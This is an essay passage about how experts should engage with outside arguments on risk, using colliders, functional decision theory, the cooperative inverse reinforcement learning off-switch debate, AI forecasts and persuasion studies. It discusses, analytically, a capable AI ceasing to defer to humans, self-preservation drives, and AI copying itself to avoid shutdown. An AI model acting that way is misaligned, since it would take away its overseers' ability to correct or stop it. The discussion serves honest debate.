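The chance of disaster if an argument fails matters as much as the chance that it fails. Wilczek's argument about black holes turned out to rest on doubtful assumptions, so physicists needed another argument, but this didn't make it likely that RHIC would destroy the Earth.

Several arguments are much safer than one if they can't all fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion. One argument for the LHC's safety relied on Hawking radiation and another on the existence of old white dwarfs. The people involved were less independent than the arguments, since Wilczek helped review a danger he had raised and Mangano worked on both the white dwarf paper and CERN's review. An outside expert could therefore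 have contributed more by looking for a new way to test the conclusion than by rechecking a calculation several specialists had already checked.

### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory in a 2017 paper. It is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, people should take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside. Under functional decision theory, people treat their choice as the answer given by a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. If the answer is to take only the closed box, the predictor will have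 foreseen that and filled it. Followers of this theory therefore usually get $1 million, while followers of causal decision theory usually get $1,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit it after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he explained his objections on his blog in 2018 because Yudkowsky and Soares were well-known figures from outside academia and he wanted to show why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers.

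One objection to functional decision theory concerns blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. Functional decision theory can imply that they should refuse, on the grounds that blackmailers leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone who is *already* being blackmailed, since they can no longer choose not to be.

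In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory, he should have children. A man in the same position who followed causal decision theory would not have children and would have a better life. That is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their main argument is that people who follow their theory do better.

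Schwarz also pointed out that people can get many of the theory's benefits in a simpler way. Someone who hates giving in to blackmailers more than they fear ruin will refuse to pay under causal decision theory too, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. On this view, we should change what an agent wants and keep causal decision theory.

Defenders of the theory replied on LessWrong that the case of the miserable father is rigged, because it stipulates which theory the man's father used. If the father had followed *causal* decision theory, he would have had no children, and the son who follows causal decision theory wouldn't exist. On blackmail, they argued that we should judge a way of deciding by how it does overall, including the times when no blackmailer turns up.

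That reply works only if blackmailers are good at predicting who would pay. Suppose they approach everyone who would pay and a fraction *q* of those who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy if *q* times the cost of ruin is less than the payment. If ruin costs $1 million and the blackmailer wants $100,000, refusing is better if *q* is below 10%. If the blackmailer wants only $1, as in Schwarz's example, *q* has to be below one in a million. So the theory gives the answer that Schwarz finds absurd only when blackmailers almost never approach someone who would refuse. In that case, hardly anyone who follows the theory will face the choice.

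Both sides could accept this calculation and still disagree. Schwarz asks which act is best for a person in a given situation, while the theory's defenders ask which way of deciding leaves people best off across situations. More examples won't settle which question a theory of rational choice should answer. A reader who knows that the disagreement rests on this can skip most of the later debate, which continued on LessWrong after the philosopher William MacAskill posted a separate critique in 2019.

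A referee's report takes perhaps a few days, and this one was worth the time. Yudkowsky and Soares learned what specialists objected to, and because Schwarz published his report, everyone else could too. In 2020 the Journal of Philosophy, one of the most selective in the subject, published a defence of the theory by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Their paper was already circulating when Schwarz wrote his post, so he doesn't deserve credit for it, but its publication suggests that philosophers were willing to consider the theory when someone who knew their literature helped to present it.

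### Fifty hours on one model

In the next case, the academic rather than the non-academic writer is the outsider. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at Berkeley, worked with Stuart Russell and two others to publish a model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the model, a person and a robot play a game in which both score points for giving the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to work it out, for instance by watching the person.

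A companion paper used the same idea to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and she always judges correctly, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 6. If *u* is the plan's unknown value to the owner, then in general

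*E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)*

so the robot never loses by leaving the decision to an owner who judges correctly. But once the robot is certain what *u* is, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by deferring. LessWrong's regulars call this the problem of fully updated deference. They worry that a very capable machine would learn all it could about what people want and then have no reason to obey them.

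Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor at MIT, argued on Twitter over five days with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, about the model's reception. The exchange seems to date from 2025, since one participant said the site had improved in the roughly two years since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

Hadfield-Menell said that for ten years people from the LessWrong community had sought him out at his laboratory and at conferences to convince him that his model didn't solve alignment. He had never thought it did. He regarded it as a language for analysing alignment problems and comparing solutions. The strongest claim he could find in the companion paper was that "giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs". He had explained this many times in person, and said other academics understood it without trouble. He also gave an example that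 anyone could check. A 2018 workshop paper was presented as dropping his earlier work's assumption that the robot has the right model of what people might want, although one of his 2017 papers had explicitly studied what happens when that model is wrong.

Habryka found it bizarre to hear that LessWrong had dismissed the idea. He had read the paper more than five times and spent at least 50 hours on it, including about 30 in conversation. LessWrong had over 100 posts on the subject, and several researchers had worked on it full-time for years. He thought the critics were mostly responding to Russell, who was far better known and had promoted the model in books and talks as something close to a solution. Habryka also searched the site and found no comment from Hadfield-Menell correcting the misunderstanding.

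Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at the same Berkeley centre, agreed with parts of both accounts. He accepted that Russell had presented the model differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't explained himself on LessWrong, but guessed that the typical commenter there had never read the paper. He also remembered Hadfield-Menell explaining it to him correctly in about 2017, and regretted never writing the explanation up. Rohin Shah had written on the forum that the model "is not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system", but the misunderstanding persisted. According to Chan, academics made the same mistake, and peer reviewers had criticised a related paper because they mistook its framework for an algorithm.

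Chan thought the whole conversation could have gone considerably better if someone had spent about 25 hours using the model to analyse a proposal that LessWrong's readers already cared about. Habryka alone had spent twice that, and Hadfield-Menell thought he had spent a similar amount of time explaining the model. The people involved had patience and goodwill, at least at the start, but they spent their hours on whether the model solves alignment, and Hadfield-Menell had been willing to say from the beginning that it doesn't.

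The public argument did some good, because it prompted Habryka to talk to another of the centre's former students, who helped him see a point in the companion paper that he had missed. He then spent over an hour writing a summary, in which he accepted that what Hadfield-Menell was trying to do had received little attention and called this sad. Hadfield-Menell declined to read it, because it opened by disputing a claim about academic norms that he didn't want to debate. Habryka responded with an insult. By then the two had been arguing for days about how academics treat one another's work, a question they didn't need to settle to agree about the paper.

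This case suggests that experts and non-academic writers both have a duty to engage with each other's work. Anyone who publicly criticises a paper should read it first, whether they are a professor or a forum user. The LessWrong users who attacked the 2016 paper without reading it did what they rightly complain about when professors dismiss their forum. It was not wrong to criticise Russell's public statements, but the users who did so should have said that those statements were their target, and should not have taken their objections to his graduate student.

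Hadfield-Menell had no duty to post on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky had no duty to publish in journals, but staying away makes each of them less likely to be understood there. Habryka compared Hadfield-Menell to someone who turns up at an academic conference to complain that nobody there understood their blog post. Academics could say the same to a LessWrong writer who complains that professors ignore the forum. People who want a community to understand their work usually have to explain it somewhere that the community reads. If they find that too unpleasant, someone like Chan can do it for them.

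### Two forecasts and a joint statement

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and very different accounts of where AI was going. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027, soon become vastly superhuman and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. Days later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades because people and organisations took a long time to adapt.

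The two groups debated in public, and a reader of Transformer commented that they had also worked together closely. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind "AI 2027" published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk about what they agreed on.

They agreed on more than their titles suggest. They all expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it can do essentially everything people can, and none of them thought AI that capable would be normal if it arrived soon. They accepted that such AI might not arrive this decade, that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that alignment was unsolved. They didn't want AI systems to control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They supported more transparency from AI companies, and wanted governments to be able to notice if a company was secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

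The first two of those points are conditional claims of the kind Ballantyne recommends. Both groups could accept "if AI that capable arrives soon, it won't be normal" because they disagreed about whether it was likely to arrive soon. So evidence about how fast AI was improving and spreading could change one group's conclusions, but another essay on whether superhuman AI would be a big deal couldn't.

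A list of agreed points can be bland, since anyone can find something to agree on if it is vague enough, and "more transparency" is nearly that vague. The essay also did not resolve the main disagreement. But it was still useful, and neither group had to persuade the other of anything. A government official who had assumed that the two groups would give opposite advice could now see several policies that both supported.

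### When depth pays

| Dispute | Effort | Result | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliders | Four reviewers in 1999, then two major analyses in 2008 | Strong reasons to dismiss specific dangers, reused for a later collider | Nature had already run similar experiments |
| Functional decision theory | A referee's report, a public version and years of replies | Clear objections, but no agreement | The two sides wanted a theory to answer different questions |
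| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | At least 50 hours from Habryka and probably as many from Hadfield-Menell | Little progress until they argued in public | They had never agreed on what the model was for |
| "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" | Public debate and a joint essay | Agreed policies, with the forecasts still far apart | They wrote down what they agreed on |

The collider physicists had a great advantage because they could check the claim by calculation. If a collider could make a black hole that eats the Earth, that would have implications for white dwarfs, which astronomers can observe. We have no similar observations of whether planets survive building superintelligent AI. Price thinks this difference is only one of degree, because engineers often have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgment, as they did before the Challenger disaster. That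 is a good reason not to ignore a risk merely because nobody can calculate it, but it doesn't help an expert judge whether spending three weeks on a proposal would settle anything.

Most alignment proposals contain at least one claim that an expert could settle, even if she couldn't settle the overall conclusion. If the stranger's 40 pages depend on a training method that makes a network admit its mistakes, the researcher can test that method on a small model in a week. She should do this before she reads the moral philosophy on page 30, because if the method fails, the rest probably doesn't matter. If a proposal has no such claim, a longer reading will probably help her understand the disagreement much better without resolving it, as happened in the argument over functional decision theory. That may be worth a few days if the theory has many followers, but hardly if it has only one.

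Before she does any of this, she should write down the claim in two or three sentences and ask the author whether she has it right. Suppose this takes an hour and the proposal would take 30. If one time in five she has misread the claim badly enough to waste those 30 hours, the check saves her six hours on average. Hadfield-Menell and Habryka could have saved far more. Jaffe and colleagues did something similar for strangelets by listing the four conditions for a disaster. Anyone who still worried could then say which of the four they disputed.

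The exchange should also leave something in writing that other people can find. Hadfield-Menell's explanations in person often worked eventually, but each reached only the people in the room, and then someone else came to his laboratory with the same objection. Schwarz's report took one person's time and is still useful to anyone who comes across the theory. If the author of a proposal doesn't want to be named, the researcher can publish her analysis without naming them.

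Finally, both sides need to know when they will stop. Editors decide this for referees, but an exchange on Twitter has no editor. Jaffe and colleagues set their own limit when they refused to pursue every assumption that might make the strangelet scenario possible. Such a limit is only fair if it leaves room for new evidence, and in the black-hole case physicists reopened the question when string theory gave them a reason to. The researcher could tell the author that she will spend three days on the training method, answer one reply and then publish her findings. She could add that she will come back after that only for a new experiment or an error in her work.

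## Whether engagement changes minds

Six studies since 2022, ranging from a five-minute reading to 80 hours of paid discussion, bear on how likely engagement is to change minds. People who were new to the arguments about existential risk from AI often changed their minds, but people who already had a considered view hardly did. Four of the six studies date from 2022 and 2023, when AI was far weaker, so they are better evidence of how readily people change their minds than of what experts think today.

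### A few minutes of reading

The least intensive test, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was a short passage in the middle of a questionnaire. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of the respondents, two-thirds were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey.

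Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to consider it, so the 77% is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks.

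Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract must therefore be wrong that only 21% "had heard of" it. That figure seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or better.

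Each respondent then spent less than five minutes reading one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell on alignment, one was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a comparison. The 87 people who continued past the reading became slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance for any of the passages.

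With only about 22 readers per passage, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Field suggests that readers reacted so similarly to such different texts because they hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. A simpler explanation is that five minutes was too little time to change their minds. Some respondents also had objections to the argument, which aren't a sign of a closed mind. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a set of data points.

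Perhaps experts need different introductions to AI risk from the ones that people in the safety community admire. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave eight introductions, some of them recorded talks, to about 28 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Next came a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The introductions by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in the safety community admire, took the last three places.

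The authors preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. In their comments, they asked for evidence and realism, and several disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. These preferences might suggest that Steinhardt's writing is a good choice for convincing machine-learning researchers.

LessWrong readers pointed out that the posts by Steinhardt in the pilot made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. One reader remarked that an article unrelated to AI risk might have won by these measures. The surveyed researchers could also see who had written each piece, so they may have been rating reputations, and Gates's own talk came second in a survey that prominently displayed Gates's name. The pilot is decent evidence of what machine-learning researchers will read without irritation,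 but it didn't measure whether any of the pieces changed their views on the risk.

### An hour of talk

The newest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), did survey people both before and after, using the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares presented the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

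About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, and the median rose by only one, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
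|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The trend across the first three rows is fairly convincing. The last row is based on two self-described experts, so we can't conclude from it that experts generally become less worried. Kestin and Soares think experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the suggestion that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

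The audience was unusual. Its members chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023. The study had no comparison group, the audience answered again straight after the talk, and the speaker co-wrote both the book and the study. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have reported what they thought the organisers wanted to hear.

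Those who had known only a little also became much more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this makes it more likely that people were really updating their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive talk with a false conclusion would also leave newcomers more worried and more confident. An hour is also a weak basis for confidence about a question specialists have argued over for two decades.

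One-to-one conversations may do more to change minds. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the standard arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. The researchers were split on both.

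Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. As at Harvard, many were newcomers, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment before. But an interviewer can also answer a researcher's particular objection, which a questionnaire passage or a public lecture can't do.

The 51% is hard to interpret. It relies on self-reports, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed. A "lasting effect" could mean that a researcher had become more sceptical, or had merely learned that alignment was a research field. Another result, that 24 of 58 researchers had changed their minds about something during the interview, is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes.

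The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Around a fifth of the researchers said that AI with general, human-like abilities would never exist, and the most common reason was that they didn't see the progress so far leading to it. Repeating the interviews now would reach far fewer people who had never considered the matter, so it might change fewer minds.

### Months of argument

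If an hour is too short to change settled views, a few months should be long enough. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would help them agree on good predictions. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

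The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is safer when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They think the second explanation fits the behavior of the people most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and who overestimated how worried everyone else was.

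Participants offered more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind it. Another had changed his mind in many good conversations but doubted he ever had in a slow comment thread, and wished he could have called people. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

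The institute tested these complaints the following spring. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute paid them by the hour for eight weeks. The sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, which suggests a total of about 1,200 hours.

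They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 was released that spring, a change they would have noticed without the project. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

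The sceptics' small changes may mean even less than that, because estimates of small probabilities can depend on the answer format. When the institute surveyed the public during the earlier tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Practised forecasters are probably much less sensitive to the format, but a move from 0.10% to 0.12% is still very weak evidence of a change of mind.

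Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the deadlock. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Some participants also still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

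One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* blamed the people who failed to persuade. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument can't convince clever people with a record of good predictions, its supporters should conclude that it isn't nearly good enough. The commenter added that the supporters have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

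That argument is weakened by the fact that a good record over two years doesn't, so far, show who is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so nobody can yet say which group should have changed its mind.

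### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field thinks some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, experts who read more of this writing would become more concerned, and their failure to read it would be a serious problem.

In the survey, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was a little stronger (−0.30) for the belief that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and close to zero (0.09) for the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These correlations are too weak to support Field's conclusion that lack of familiarity "strongly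 correlated" with lower concern.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether familiarity or worry came first. Someone who reads about instrumental convergence may start to worry, but someone who is already worried has more reason to read about it, and may take a job where everyone uses the term. The small group of safety researchers in Field's survey could account for much of the correlation. On the five-point scale for whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and academics averaged 3.3. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was also one and a half standard deviations higher than everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

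The Harvard audience doesn't fit Field's explanation either. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them, and afterwards they gave lower ones. But people who had read the arguments and dismissed them probably didn't attend.

People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know that term. The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that their worry comes from unfamiliarity with it.

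Field assigned the readings at random, which was the right way to test whether an argument changes minds, but the passages were too short. A better experiment would have experts spend several hours reading either a good account of the risk or good criticism of it, then survey both groups six months later.

### Persuasion is a poor measure of success

Persuading people is an improvement only if the conclusion is true. If the case for catastrophe is wrong, the talk left the Harvard newcomers worse informed, and the sceptics were right not to change their minds. If it is right, the talk succeeded, but the sceptics gained little from their 80 hours. Engagement can be useful in either case, and some of its other benefits are easier to check.

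One benefit of engagement is finding mistakes. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations on other subjects, in which rivals did research together. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another said their team discovered that its results contradicted an existing model partly because of a choice it had made in analysing the data. None of the 29 came from a collaboration that broke down, so the method may look better here than it is.

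The stranger's proposal could improve in the same way. If the researcher shows that the step on page 7 fails and the author repairs or removes it, the exchange has done some good, even if they still disagree about the chance of extinction. The researcher can also learn from a text whose conclusion she rejects.

Engagement can also locate a crux. The participants in the adversarial collaboration and its organisers came up with about 250 candidates, and the organisers had everyone forecast the most promising 33. For each, they wanted to know how far the answer would move people's estimates of catastrophe. If *C* is the event in question, consistent estimates have to satisfy

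*P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe | C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe | not C)*

People's current beliefs have to equal the average of what they expect to believe later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to something that would raise her estimate above 1%. This is partly why no single question did much to close the gap. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

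That is a small result for 1,200 hours, but the crux is useful. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments and said they would respond to a demonstration, while the concerned group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. An experiment is therefore more likely to convince a sceptic than another essay. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes, so an expert who wants to understand this disagreement can spend less time on them.

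For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect colleagues they trust to change their views only in response to surprising new information. If that is right, an expert who changes her mind should say so publicly and explain why, because her colleagues may learn more from that than from reading the argument themselves.

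Finally, other people can learn from an exchange that changes neither side's mind. The physicists who studied black holes at the Large Hadron Collider never satisfied Walter Wagner, but later physicists could use their work. The forecasters' project also gave outsiders a much better idea of what the two groups disagreed about. Both groups thought that AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

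Several sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. An official who saw only the final medians, 0.12% and 20%, could easily assume the sceptics wanted nothing done.

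## Who should bear the cost: writers, paid reviewers, forums and journals

Much of the researcher's work on the 40-page proposal would be finding the main claim, working out what the invented terms mean and looking for earlier papers on the same idea. The author could do this before sending the proposal, and then none of its readers would have to.

Suppose it takes 100 hours to turn a forum post into a proper paper, and the paper saves each expert reader 2 hours. If everyone's time is worth the same, the time saved makes up for the time spent after 50 readers. If the author's time is worth a tenth of an expert's, 5 are enough. So it's reasonable to ask an unknown author to do this work first. The case is weaker for an established alignment researcher, who could spend the 100 hours on new research.

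### Cowen's demand for a refereed model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading paper that formally modeled the risk from human-level AI and had passed peer review at a major science journal. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he concluded that there was no such paper. Well-informed people he asked couldn't name one either. Cowen argued that if the chance of catastrophe is even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. He thought people who believe the world is at stake should be obsessed with building such a model, if only to convince everyone else. If the top journals rejected them unfairly, they could post the paper and the referees' reports online and try a lesser journal. He added that none of this showed the claims about AI risk were wrong.

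Cowen repeated the challenge on a podcast, which the EA Forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes. He said that people who worry about climate change or COVID can point to models, and that others can decide whether they like the assumptions and test the models against data.

He had already looked at Carlsmith's report, which does contain a calculation. Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems capable of strategic planning will be feasible by 2070 (65%), that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%), and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%). He then estimates the chance that some misaligned systems will seek power in damaging ways (65%), that humanity will permanently lose control as a result (40%), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95%).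 Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplies them:

*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

Cowen said this wasn't close to what he wanted. A climate model calculates warming from physics and measurements, whereas Carlsmith's inputs are his own judgments, and multiplying them can't make them more reliable.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied to Cowen in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) republished. He agreed that alignment researchers hadn't tried hard enough to write formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for the risk. But he didn't think a formal model would reveal much. He wanted to show that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, because people who accepted that would want to investigate it whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

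One person on the EA Forum thought that any mathematical model would be a pretence of knowledge while nobody knew where the technology was heading. Another built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check on them. That person sent the model to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

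Two years later Cowen thought events had proved him right. A blogger who writes as titotal had examined the forecasting model behind "AI 2027", and Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) reprinted the main criticisms. The forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve on which the length of task AI can complete becomes infinite within a couple of years, even if it starts at nanoseconds. A curve can do this if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months:

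*4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40*

The forecasters had given few reasons for choosing such a curve. They also seemed to have shown the public a different curve from the one they used in their calculations.

This is good evidence for Cowen's demand for a written model, because critics could find these faults only because the forecasters had written one down. It's weaker evidence for his demand for journal publication, since titotal found the faults without a journal and published them in a blog post. Referees might have caught some of them before the scenario became famous, though, and that would have helped because a correction seldom reaches everyone who read the original.

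Titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the past data just as well but gave drastically different forecasts. So a model can be explicit without settling the main question. An author who can't produce a convincing model can still list the assumptions and show how changing each one affects the conclusion, which saves an expert a lot of time.

### Why alignment researchers avoid journals

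David Krueger, the Montreal professor who reported the "mount stupid" complaint, has urged alignment researchers outside universities to publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, the reasons they gave him for not doing so were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

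Krueger found these reasons weak. He argued that a researcher's most useful reader might be a stranger, and that people who can't write a paper can learn or hire help. He concluded that the real problem was incentives, and that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. He also offered a cynical explanation for not publishing, which is that it makes the researcher a gatekeeper whom newcomers have to ask, and keeps anyone more experienced from making the work obsolete.

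Some forum users answered that journals should change instead. Experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public, so other readers learn more from the comments than from a referee's verdict, and months sooner. One researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas through his blog and correspondence than would have known them through papers. He also thought that meeting a conference's requirements would at least halve the research done on some projects.

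He may well be right about his own work, but he is unusually good at finding readers. Open comment is an excellent form of review when a post attracts competent commenters, but the organisers of the new Alignment journal say that only the most popular forum posts reliably attract them. Authors are also poor judges of whether publishing is worth the trouble, because they do all the work and most of the benefit goes to other people.

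Writers can get most of that benefit without waiting for referees if they write to the standard of a paper and post it as a preprint. Several people with academic backgrounds reported that machine-learning colleagues had found LessWrong posts so hard to follow that they couldn't tell whether the posts were wrong. A clear preprint would solve that problem, but posting one on arXiv has become harder for outsiders, who now need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author.

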